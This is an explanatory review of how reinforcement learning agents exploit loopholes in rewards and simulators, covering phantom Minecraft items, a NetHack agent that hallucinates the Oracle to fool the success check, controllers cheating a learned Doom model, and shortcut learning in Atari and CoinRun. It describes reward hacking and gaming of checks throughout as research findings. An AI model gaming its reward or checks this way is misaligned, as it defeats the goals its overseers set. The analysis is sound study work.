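Physical equipment and neural network simulators also have gaps of this kind. In 2002, Bird and Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The evolutionary algorithm opened and closed switches on a real circuit board to connect transistors in different ways. The researchers left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's frequency, to force the algorithm to find an unusual solution.

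In one experiment, researchers rewarded circuits for producing any measurable signal, for having a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and for keeping that frequency steady. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but when they examined its output on an oscilloscope, the frequency was fluctuating rapidly.

The circuit was working as a radio. The metal tracks on the board served as an aerial and picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and the transistors amplified these signals. The scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds at a time, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. Some of the radio signals were steady enough over that period to pass.

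Dharna and colleagues don't mention a repair in their account of the experiment. Two possible repairs are sampling for longer, which would expose the unsteady frequency, and moving the board away from the computers, which would remove the signal it was amplifying. The circuit would probably fail after either change, whereas a real oscillator would still work after both. The radio was therefore fragile in the sense that critics of deep learning have in mind, but it contained no neural network.

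### Items that were never crafted

In Minecraft, players turn raw materials into tools, which they need to collect better materials. They make a crafting table from wood, use it to make a wooden pickaxe, and after many more steps can make diamond tools. A skilled player needs more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to get that far. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play through the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person.

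"Video PreTraining (VPT)" first trained a network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing Minecraft. This foundation model made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for paid human players. The paper then used reinforcement learning to try to improve the model, rewarding it for obtaining items on the way to better tools.

Dharna and colleagues describe a gap in a reward used in Minecraft. The game has a recipe book that helps players arrange materials for crafting. If a player clicks on an item in the book and closes the inventory before the materials have moved into place, the item appears in the inventory, but the game doesn't count it as crafted and the player can't use it. The program that gave the reward checked the inventory, so it gave rewards for these items too.

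The foundation model learned to collect phantom items during reinforcement learning. It couldn't use a phantom crafting table to make a pickaxe, so it got stuck. The researchers suspect this was the main reason it failed to learn even the steps needed for a wooden pickaxe.

A second agent avoided the trap. It started from the early-game model, which had learned from videos of the first few minutes of play, when people make tables and simple tools. Dharna and colleagues describe this model as trained only on such videos, but Baker and colleagues say they made it by giving the foundation model extra training, and *GROOT* (2023) describes the same sequence. The early-game model therefore had all of the foundation model's training, plus more on the basic steps.

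A small calculation shows why practice could matter. Suppose that a crafting table earns 1 point, that all the later items together earn 9, and that an agent with a real table goes on to get them with probability *p*. Then:

value of a phantom table = 1

value of a real table = 1 + 9*p*

For a beginner, *p* is almost zero. The two tables are worth about the same, and the phantom one costs no wood. If *p* rises to one third, the real table is worth four times as much, and reinforcement learning has a strong reason to prefer it. (These numbers are only for illustration, and the real rewards were more complicated.)

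The foundation model also had few chances to learn the difference. Its reinforcement learning games lasted ten minutes, and at its usual rate it would have made a real table about once in 30 games. Even then, it would have benefited only if it made a pickaxe in the remaining time.

Dharna and colleagues attribute the solution to a better starting model and do not describe a repair to the reward. An obvious repair would be to reward only items that the game counts as crafted. The agent that relied on phantom tables would then earn nothing for them, but it would still have no pickaxe. A new agent trained from the foundation model would not be drawn to phantom tables, but real tables would still be rare at first.

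The agent trained from the early-game model went on to craft diamond tools. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a later study of the VPT agent after reinforcement learning, found that the agent obtained an iron pickaxe in about 80% of games and described its behaviour as very consistent. Each game was in a newly generated world, so the agent's crafting did not depend on a familiar map.

This suggests that the phantom items came from too little skill, and that the same kind of network could learn a sound strategy. But it is not a clean experiment, because Baker and colleagues trained each model only once due to the cost, and nobody seems to have tested the foundation model with the phantom items disabled.

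### Hallucinating the goal

More ability had the opposite effect in NetHack. In one standard task, an agent must find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. The agent receives 50 points for reaching the Oracle and nothing before then. Earlier methods had made no real progress without learning from human demonstrations.

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) added a second reward based on the choices of a language model, Llama 2. NetHack displays short messages such as "The door opens." The researchers gave Llama 2 many pairs of these messages and had it choose which one suggested better play. They then trained a smaller network to predict these choices and used the predictions as rewards. An agent could now earn rewards for opening doors, killing monsters and going downstairs, long before it came near the Oracle.

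With both rewards, the agent completed the task in about 30% of games according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. But it almost never left the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating the mold made the character hallucinate, so other monsters appeared on the screen as random creatures from elsewhere in the game. The agent then approached a monster but, unlike usual, did not attack it. If the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success detected the Oracle's symbol next to the agent and awarded the 50 points.

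Agents trained on the task reward alone found neither this trick nor the real Oracle, so their failure to use the trick doesn't show that they were playing more honestly. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the second reward gave the agent new abilities, which it could use to exploit the first. Dharna and colleagues report a similar suggestion, that the agent could explore more deeply and so came across rarer parts of the game.

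The exploit may have resulted partly from Llama 2's particular preferences, as well as from greater ability. Klissarov and colleagues list several messages about killing monsters, and two that offer the player a corpse to eat, among those that the learned reward rated most highly. An agent rewarded for seeing such messages should spend more time around dead monsters, and sooner or later come across a dead yellow mold.

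In another experiment that supports this, the researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2 without changing the meaning much. For example, they asked it to comment on uncertainty and called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". The resulting rewards led the agent to go down into the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The game, the loophole and the learning method were the same in both cases.

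The researchers fixed the task so that reaching the Oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Motif could still solve it, though less often. This is unusually good evidence that the learning method could learn the intended task, and that the loophole had been an easier way to get the same reward.

It is much weaker evidence about the agent that had learned to eat the mold. Klissarov and colleagues do not report running that agent unchanged on the repaired task, and it would almost certainly have failed, since it rarely left the first level. Surviving there for thousands of turns takes skill, and so does knowing when not to attack. But the monsters on the lower levels are more dangerous, and the agent had hardly any experience with them.

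The two games may differ in what happened after the agent took the reward. In Minecraft, the agent could not use a phantom table to make the things a real one would have allowed, so the loophole became less attractive as the agent improved. In NetHack, the false Oracle brought the full 50 points, and the agent had nothing further to lose. A better player would have a reason to stop using the mold only if it could reach the real Oracle more quickly or more reliably.

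## What happens when the exploit leaves the simulator

People who train a policy in a simulator usually want to use it elsewhere, so they eventually run it unchanged in the real game or on a real robot. If its score collapses there, the policy depended on something that was true only in the simulator. Such a transfer test gives the most direct evidence of whether a learned skill is fragile, although a bad result can have more ordinary causes than an exploited loophole.

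### A Doom player trained in an imitation of Doom

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a world model, a neural network that has learned to predict how an environment responds to actions. The environment was a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games exceeds 750.

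They first recorded 10,000 games of random play and then trained three networks in turn:

1. V, the vision network, has about 4.4 million parameters. It learned to compress each frame of the game into 64 numbers.
2. M, the memory network, has about 1.7 million. It learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones, the player's action and a running summary of the game so far. It also predicted whether the player was about to die.
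3. C, the controller, has only 1,088. It picks an action by taking a weighted sum of V's numbers and M's internal state.

Since M predicted both the next frame and the player's death, it could replace the game. C chose a move, M produced the next 64 numbers, and the cycle repeated without any Doom software running. Ha and Schmidhuber used an evolutionary algorithm to find the weights that let C survive longest inside M, and then put C into the real game.

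In early experiments, the controller (C) learned to cheat in the games simulated by the world model (M). In some of them, it moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. If a fireball did start to form, C could make it disappear by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real Doom. M was trained only on random play, and C's odd movements led to situations where M's predictions were wrong. C also had access to M's entire internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

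To prevent this, Ha and Schmidhuber made M more random. M produces several possible next frames with probabilities, and the program draws one of them. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a very low temperature the program nearly always takes the most likely frame, and at a high one it often takes unlikely ones. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

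| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game | Difference in averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | +1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | +1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

For comparison, random moves in the real game survived 210 steps on average, and the best entry on a public leaderboard survived 820.

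C's score drops sharply in the top row, probably because C never learned to dodge. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in M never fire, whatever C does, so it had no reason to learn. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of an exploit, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't give a separate real-game score for the controller that used them.

More randomness helped partly because it made the monsters fire. Tricks that needed M to repeat the same mistake several times in a row also became unreliable, while stepping out of a fireball's path works even if the fireball wobbles. With too much randomness, the imagined game became too hard to learn from, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing in the real game.

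When Ha and Schmidhuber submitted a version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), to the conference then known as NIPS, a reviewer asked whether adding simple noise to a deterministic model would have worked as well. They defend the more complicated design by arguing that a monster either fires or doesn't, and slightly disturbing a single prediction may never turn one outcome into the other.

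The controller that played the game in this experiment was a weighted sum, and the deep networks simulated the environment, so the exploit doesn't show that a deep network learned a brittle way to play. M's poor predictions in unfamiliar situations are a real weakness of deep learning, but here that weakness was in the simulator. The same simple controller beat the leaderboard once it had trained at a better temperature.

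### The return gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define a "performance gap" for a given policy. Without their absolute value signs, it is the generalisation gap with reality as the test setting:

return gap = average total reward in the simulator − average total reward in reality

The difference between an agent's simulated score and its real score (simulated minus real) is worth reporting with its sign, because exploiting the simulator makes it positive. In the Doom experiment, at a temperature setting of 1.15, the difference was negative because the imagined game was harder than the real one.

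Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" for the differences between a simulator and the real environment. Even when these differences are large, a policy can perform about as well in both if it doesn't rely on whatever the simulator gets wrong. For example, the learned simulator in "World Models" could not keep track of the number of monsters, yet the controller trained in it did well in the real game.

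A small return gap does not guarantee that a controller performs well in the real game, though. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the aim of transfer as making the gap as small as possible. Read literally, this would favour the controller trained at 1.30 over the one trained at 1.15, even though the 1.30 controller survived 339 fewer steps in the real game.

### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

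Suppose there are 1,000 possible strategies for a game like this one. A model predicts 990 of them perfectly, and the best of these survives 1,100 steps. For the other ten, the model wrongly predicts that no monster will fire, so it predicts they will survive 2,100 steps when they would survive only 200.

This is an accurate model by most standards. Its average error is

(10 × 1,900) ÷ 1,000 = 19 steps

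Picking a strategy at random gives a 1% chance of getting one with a bad prediction. But an optimiser picks the strategy with the highest predicted score, which is certain to be one of the ten with bad predictions. Its predicted score is 2,100 steps, but its actual score is 200. Even in a partial search, trying ten strategies at random and keeping the one with the highest predicted score gives about a 10% chance of ending up with a bad one, and trying 100 gives a chance of nearly two thirds.

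Underestimating a strategy does much less harm. If the model had wrongly predicted that ten mediocre strategies would fail, the optimiser would have ignored them.

The example also shows what randomness does. Suppose each of the ten bad strategies works only if the model makes the same mistake 20 times in a row, and that added noise breaks the pattern 10% of the time at each step. The trick then succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and its predicted score falls to

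0.12 × 2,100 + 0.88 × 200 ≈ 430 steps

If ordinary dodging still survives about 1,100 steps, the optimiser will now choose dodging.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from their real performance. It proves that when policies can vary continuously, at least one such pair exists unless the model ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same value. However, the two policies might be almost equally good, and the proof doesn't show that training would find them.

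The paper's results on planning horizons are more useful in practice. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, across all situations and actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a simple version of the paper's bound allows a reversal of up to 100δ when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and up to 10,000δ when it is 0.99. If δ is 0.01, the bound allows a reversal of 1 point out of a possible 10 in the first case and 100 out of a possible 100 in the second, so in the second case it guarantees nothing. Actual reversals may be much smaller, but δ can be large even for a video model that is excellent on average, because it measures the model's worst error.

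### Robots that turned exactly ninety degrees

Roboticists worried about this long before anyone trained agents in learned models. In 1992 Rodney Brooks said that programs that worked well on simulated robots were nearly certain to fail completely on real ones.

Three years later, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the idea in *Noise and The Reality Gap* with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They built a simulator from careful measurements of its motors and sensors, and evolved small neural networks to control the simulated robot. Some networks evolved without noise, some with as much noise as the real robot had, and some with twice as much. The researchers ran the evolution five times at each noise level for each of two tasks. They then loaded the networks onto the real robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of ten.

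| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Moving towards a light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The marks were subjective and the samples small, so I wouldn't put much weight on the averages. The individual failures are more informative. One network that evolved without noise scored well in simulation by turning exactly ninety degrees each time, which kept the robot circling the room. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it drifted off this circuit and hit obstacles on one side, which the network didn't respond to.

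Too much noise in the simulator caused a different failure. One light-seeking network used a sensor on each side of the robot. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors caught too little light to register. In the simulator, the doubled noise kept pushing their readings over the threshold, which drove the robot forward. On the real robot, which had less noise, the same network jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Adding noise therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will avoid exploits, because the policy can come to depend on the noise.

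These networks were tiny, typically with 10 to 12 neurons, and came from evolutionary search, so depth can't explain their failures.

### Training in many simulators at once

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI measured a clear failure to transfer from simulation to a real robot hand. The hand had to rotate an object to reach one goal after another. A policy trained in an ordinary simulator reached a median of zero consecutive goals on the real hand. A policy trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's properties during training, reached a median of 13. Leaving out only the variation in physical properties reduced the median to 2. OpenAI interleaved the trials on one robot in case the hand changed over the session.

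The zero doesn't prove that the policy exploited a bug. Aljalbout and colleagues list many ordinary differences between simulators and reality, such as simplified friction, batteries that lose voltage under load and parts that wear out. A policy that grips just hard enough for the simulated friction will drop a more slippery object, even though it exploited no bug. Such a policy is still fragile if a person would barely notice the difference.

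*Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives typical settings for randomisation. Each copy of the simulator multiplies the robot's joint stiffness and damping by random factors between 0.3 and 3, and adds noise to the robot's readings and actions at every step. Some systems adjust the variation automatically, such as the one in *EigenDEXplore* (2026), which widens the ranges of sensor noise, delays and physical properties whenever the policy reaches a set level of success.

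The choice of what to vary during training matters. In *AffordSim* (2026), the strongest of five policies put a real banana on a plate in five of ten attempts after training with varied backgrounds, object positions and lighting. Without varied positions, it succeeded in only one of ten.

Randomising the simulator's settings makes a trick unreliable if it needs a particular friction value or an exact delay. It doesn't remove a fault that every copy of the simulator shares, such as the one that allowed box surfing in hide-and-seek.

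### Boxes that jump into the hand

Learned video models are now good enough to train real robots, and policies exploit them much as C exploited M. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues trained policies for three robots entirely inside models learned from recordings of those robots. An arm had to push a T-shaped block into position, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal, and a humanoid had to lift a box by its handle.

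The humanoid's policy learned to move its hand into a lifting pose, which made the imagined box jump into its grasp. In another imagined attempt, the hand stayed well away from the box and pulled it closer with what Amigo and colleagues call an "invisible force".

The researchers used transfer tests to repair the model. They ran the policy that exploited it on the real humanoid, where the box stayed put, and recorded exactly the situations that the model got wrong. They added these recordings to the model's training data, trained a new policy, looked for new exploits and repeated the process. Seven rounds produced 4.4 hours of recordings, on top of 16.5 hours of unstructured play.

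The final policies succeeded in nine out of ten real attempts with the block, nine with the cube and eight with the box. With so few attempts, the true rate for the box could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Policies trained only in a smaller, less accurate model failed every time on all three tasks. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, succeeded in only one out of ten attempts with the block, four with the cube and one with the box, even though it trained in the same large models. The tables of real-robot results don't include a policy from the unrepaired humanoid model, so it's unclear how much the seven rounds contributed.

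PPO also found a loophole that did not depend on a faulty model. When training episodes were short, its policy kept approaching the cube and backing away to collect small rewards. A robot could do the same with a real cube, so a transfer test that measured only reward would not detect the loophole.

*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) tests more cleanly how much the model matters. It compares a policy trained in a learned model with one trained after the model was repaired using simulated examples of different actions taken from the same starting point. Each policy made 50 real-world attempts in each of four scenes, with the same object placements. The order was random, and the operator didn't know which policy was running. Success rose from 46.0% to 76.5% overall, and from 14% to 62% in the hardest scene, which had two steps. The same learning method did much better with a better model,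 so many of the original policy's failures came from errors in the model it had trained in.

### Penalising what the model doesn't know

Repairing a model with real recordings is slow and can damage the robot. A cheaper approach is to keep the policy away from situations where the model is likely to be wrong. A common version changes the reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × estimated uncertainty

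One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example with 1,000 strategies, the penalty on the ten bad ones would have to exceed 1,000 steps in total before the optimiser selected genuine dodging. Too large a penalty would also steer the optimiser away from good strategies that are merely unfamiliar.

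*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a stricter version, MOReL, from 2020. When the imagined agent enters a situation with high uncertainty, it stays stuck there, so it can't exploit what the model would have predicted next. *HaWMPO* (2026) applies a softer penalty to robot policies, reducing the reward for stretches of imagined video that contain severe hallucinations.

These methods work only if the model's uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong. Amigo and colleagues checked this by running their humanoid models eight times from each starting point and comparing the predictions' spread with their error. The ratio of spread to error was 0.665 for the large model and 0.275 for the small one, which they describe as "confidently wrong". A penalty based on that spread would have missed many of the small model's mistakes.

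### How large the gap is now

On some tasks, the gap between simulation and reality is now small enough that policies trained in simulators do very well in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues cite drones that learned in simulation and beat human racing champions, and four-legged robots that cross rough ground. Handling objects is harder because simulators model contact poorly.

Learned models can also improve real performance despite their faults. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a policy trained by imitation succeeded in 43.4% of real attempts across four tasks. After reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model, it succeeded in 75.1%, so the training produced a net gain even if the policy learned to exploit some of the model's errors.

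These are success rates in reality, but calculating the return gap also requires the success rate in the model. The closest recent figures come from work that uses learned models to evaluate existing policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that success rates estimated with an earlier type of model were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and that an improved model reduced this error to 7.1. Both errors were measured against a conventional simulator, so the error against a real robot could be larger.

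The errors mostly overestimate success. The earlier model in *DreamTrue* tended to show failed grasps as successes. According to the line fitted to its predictions, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 91%. *GroundedDream* (2026) also found that models without its corrections overestimated success, especially for weaker policies.

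*PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between its predicted success rates and those measured on real robots. This is encouraging for ranking policies, but a model that overestimated every policy's success rate by 20 points would have a perfect correlation. Even when the success rates match, policies can fail in different ways in the model and on real robots, so *WorldFailBench* (2026) checks whether a model reproduces the same kinds of errors and whether success drops under the same conditions.

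An average error of 7 to 13 points is far smaller than the gap in the Doom experiment, which was 90% of the maximum score at the lowest temperature. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models in *DreamTrue* only had to replay 240 action sequences from four existing policies, and no optimiser was searching for their mistakes. This is like picking one of the 1,000 strategies at random, where the average error was 19 steps. A policy trained for a long time inside the same model could have a much larger gap, which is why *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that evaluating such training still requires real interaction or interaction data kept out of training.

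## Tests that change the game after training

A real robot differs from its simulator in many ways, so when a policy fails on the robot, researchers can rarely tell which difference caused the failure. In a video game, they can change only one detail. They train an agent on the standard game, then raise the paddle by a few pixels or slow down an opponent, and run the same policy on the altered game without more training. Moving the lamp in the maze would be such a test.

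The altered game might be harder for people too, like the larger maze, so a lower score is weak evidence of fragility. One remedy is to train a second agent from scratch on the altered game and use its score to estimate how hard the game is. A better remedy is to make the game easier, so that added difficulty can't explain a failure. For example, an agent might be able to cross a road full of moving cars but fail once the cars have stopped.

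### Breakout with small changes

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents on the standard game and tested them on four variations. They raised the paddle by a few pixels, put a wall in the middle of the screen, used a block of bricks that reappeared somewhere else after each hit, or removed the bricks and gave the agent three balls to keep in play.

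The deep learning agent used A3C, a reinforcement learning method that pools the experience of many copies of an agent playing at the same time. The researchers compared it with their own system, the Schema Network, which learned rules about causes, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and worked backwards from a possible reward to the moves that would produce it. With the raised paddle, A3C averaged 0.6 points per game and the Schema Network averaged 41.4, up from 36.3 on the standard game. With the wall in the way, A3C averaged 9.6 and the Schema Network 35.2.

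These figures don't show how much A3C's score fell, because Kansky and colleagues don't give its score on the standard game. They trained it on only 200,000 frames, while other researchers used tens of millions, so it may never have learned to play Breakout well. They also write that people have no trouble with such variations, but they don't report testing anyone.

*Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports that an A3C agent trained on standard Breakout scored over 400 points on that game but at most 3 on variations with the same dynamics. Starting from the trained network gave no advantage in learning the variations and sometimes did harm.

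Kansky and colleagues ran one more test, which is easy to misread. Some bricks were now worth 1 point and others cost 1 point, depending on their colour. In training, the bad bricks made up about a third of the wall and stood in random places. An agent that ignores colour and just keeps the ball in play then earns, per brick,

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3

In the test, the good bricks filled one half of the wall and the bad bricks filled the other. If the halves are equal, the same agent earns 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 per brick. A3C averaged −3.8 points when it saw only the screen and 1.6 when the researchers also told it where the objects were. Both averages are close to zero, given how much the scores varied. An agent could get this result without losing any skill, because it may never have learned to aim by colour, which is difficult when the bad bricks are scattered among the good ones.

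### The Atari designers' own variations

Many Atari 2600 games came with alternative modes, which their designers had added to entertain human players, not to trip up neural networks. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these modes to test DQN, a well-known method that combines Q-learning with a neural network.

The researchers trained agents on the standard versions of four games for 50 million frames, then tested them in other modes of those games without further training. For comparison, they trained new agents in each of those modes for the same number of frames. They also tried regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, by penalising large weights and switching off random units during training. The table gives averages over five training runs.

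| Game and change | Trained on the standard game | Same, with regularisation | Trained on the altered game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, faster and heavier traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Hero, starts at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, bricks invisible until hit | 43 | 31 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, shields move | 259 | 456 | 754 |

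The last column helps to separate two causes of a drop. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across lanes of traffic and earns a point for each crossing. The agents averaged 31.4 points in the standard game and 15.8 when some cars changed speed, and fresh agents got 29.9 in that mode. This gives

total drop = 31.4 − 15.8 = 15.6

drop from a harder game ≈ 31.4 − 29.9 = 1.5

drop from training on a different version ≈ 29.9 − 15.8 = 14.1

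Nearly all of the loss therefore counts as fragility. In Hero, where the player searches caves for a trapped miner, the average fell from 9,034 to 82 when the game started at level 5. But fresh agents reached only 1,425, so by the same calculation about 85% of the drop reflects a harder game. The trained agents had also rarely got beyond level 3 or 4. Farebrother and colleagues still suspect that these agents had memorised routes, because level 5 adds few new rules.

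A fresh agent's score is an imperfect benchmark because it depends on how hard the game is to learn as well as how hard it is to play. In one Freeway mode with heavy traffic, every collision sends the chicken back to the start. Fresh agents scored 0.0 in this mode after 50 million frames, so comparing the trained agents with them would be pointless. The mode is still playable, since agents that had trained on the standard game with regularisation, and then for another 50 million frames in the harder mode, averaged 25.4.

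This also shows that a policy can fail completely while its network still contains something useful. In the heavy-traffic mode from the table, the same two-stage training again produced an average of 25.4, while agents trained for 100 million frames in that mode alone averaged 7.5. Part of the benefit may simply be that a network that already tends to move up the screen finds rewards sooner, as Farebrother and colleagues suggest for the networks they trained without regularisation. The A3C agents got no such benefit in Breakout, but the two studies used different methods and changed the games in different ways.

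Farebrother and colleagues also tested the agents in the altered modes every 500,000 frames of training. In the two heavy-traffic modes of Freeway, the scores rose at first, then fell as training on the standard game continued. The later training seems to have tuned the policy to the standard traffic, replacing a more general way of crossing roads. With regularisation, the scores rose throughout most of the training. These repeated tests are better evidence of overfitting than a single low score, because they follow the same agents over time.

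### Copying the opponent in Pong

A drop in score shows that the agent depended on something the researchers changed, but it may not show what that was. Researchers solved this problem for Pong, a game in which two players move paddles up and down and try to hit a ball past each other.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents designed so that a person can follow their decisions. The system starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. It calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and feeds these into a decision tree, which chooses a move by comparing one number at a time with a threshold.

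The tree of one Pong agent compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This strategy works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a slight delay. The correlation between the heights of the ball and that paddle is above 99%, so an agent that copies its opponent is nearly always in the right place. The paddle may be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

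Delfosse and colleagues then altered the game in two ways. In the first version, the opponent was invisible but kept playing. In the second, it stopped moving after returning the ball. A person can still see the ball in the first version and should find the second easier than ordinary Pong.

The agents' scores fell to the level of random play when the opponent was invisible. This happened to both ordinary deep learning agents and those with decision trees, and DQN agents did similarly badly. On a web page about their later work, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) write that agents also fail to catch the ball when the opponent is easier to beat.

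The two changes rule out different explanations. Hiding the paddle creates an image unlike any the network was trained on, which might disrupt its play even if it had been tracking the ball. A stopped paddle looks ordinary, but its height no longer matches the ball's.

The researchers also deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent, so the learning method could find a sound strategy once the shortcut was gone. But this fix required knowing what to delete, and researchers had been using Pong as a test for about a decade before this group noticed the problem.

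Importance maps, a common way of checking a network, would not have revealed this. They highlight the parts of an image that most affected a decision. For the deep learning agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as you would expect if the agents were playing sensibly, but they didn't show how the agents were using each object.

Network depth probably doesn't explain the failure, because the agents with decision trees learned the same shortcut. Neural networks could still be part of the cause, though, because Delfosse and colleagues made each tree by training a small network and then converting its policy.

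Their study also contains a contrasting example, in which agents exploit a loophole. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The deep learning agents scored fairly well without completing the level. As with the agent that stepped in and out of the light, altering the game wouldn't necessarily expose this. When the researchers instead added a reward based on the distance to the joey, their agents climbed up and completed the level.

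### Making games easier

The altered versions of Pong come from HackAtari, a tool that changes Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *HackAtari* to confront agents with new situations in familiar games. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) then used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* to test agents on simpler versions of games. They argue that earlier research had mostly made games harder, which hurts people's scores too.

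Researchers tested agents on 17 games, using several learning algorithms and network designs. The agents' scores dropped sharply on versions of the games that should have been easier. In Freeway, for example, agents that had learned to cross a busy road had trouble crossing when the cars weren't moving.

Delfosse and colleagues also had people play the games, and the people did not show the same drops. The paper gives the number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places, but this matters little for the main comparison. Kansky and colleagues had only assumed that people would cope with such changes. Testing this is important because a change that looks trivial to a researcher could still confuse players, for example by removing a cue that people also rely on.

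Performance fell least for agents that received information about objects instead of raw pixels. This fits a result from Kansky and colleagues, who gave one of their A3C agents extra information about objects. With the raised paddle, that agent averaged 11.1, compared with 0.6 for the agent that saw only the screen. But the extra information made hardly any difference with the wall or the moving block of bricks. In Pong, the agents with decision trees had a nearly perfect list of objects and still followed the wrong object.

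The other exception was IMPALA, a method that trains a network on experience from many copies of a game. Its agents stayed above human level on average, even in the altered games. Researchers usually measure this with

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

so that 0 means random play and 1 means human level. An agent could fall from 4 to 1.5 on this scale, losing more than 60% of its advantage over random play, and still be above human level. An average across games can also hide failures. If an agent scores 9 on one game and 0 on four others, its average is 1.8. IMPALA's result therefore rules out a complete collapse across the board, but it is compatible with a great deal of fragility.

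Delfosse and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The evidence is strongest in Pong, where the researchers identified the cue, broke its link with the ball and trained agents without it. In a game where the only evidence is a drop in score, the agent might have relied on one misleading cue, or it might have seen images so unfamiliar that its choices became more or less arbitrary. Both would be fragility, but removing a cue from the input could help only in the first case.

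Researchers also chose these changes themselves, unlike the modes Farebrother and colleagues used, so the results are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail after a typical change.

### A coin at the end of the level

An agent's score can also collapse even though it keeps its skill. Langosco and colleagues, whose cheese-seeking agents went to the wrong corner of the maze, studied this kind of goal misgeneralisation most closely in CoinRun, a game where the agent starts on the left of each level and has to reach a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles.

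Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels that a program had generated. Each level had a coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned a reward. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach.

The agent ran and jumped as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It handled enemies and obstacles in levels it had never played, which a policy that had memorised a sequence of moves could not have done.

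An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate alone would overstate how well it learned the task. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may just mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

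If the agent wasn't heading for the coin, it might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out which. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and it passed through and kept going each time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

The training method uses one part of the network, the actor, to choose moves and another, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to it. The actor kept moving the agent right even after the critic's estimate had passed its peak. Describing such a system as having a single wrong goal is convenient, but it leaves out this difference between the actor and the critic.

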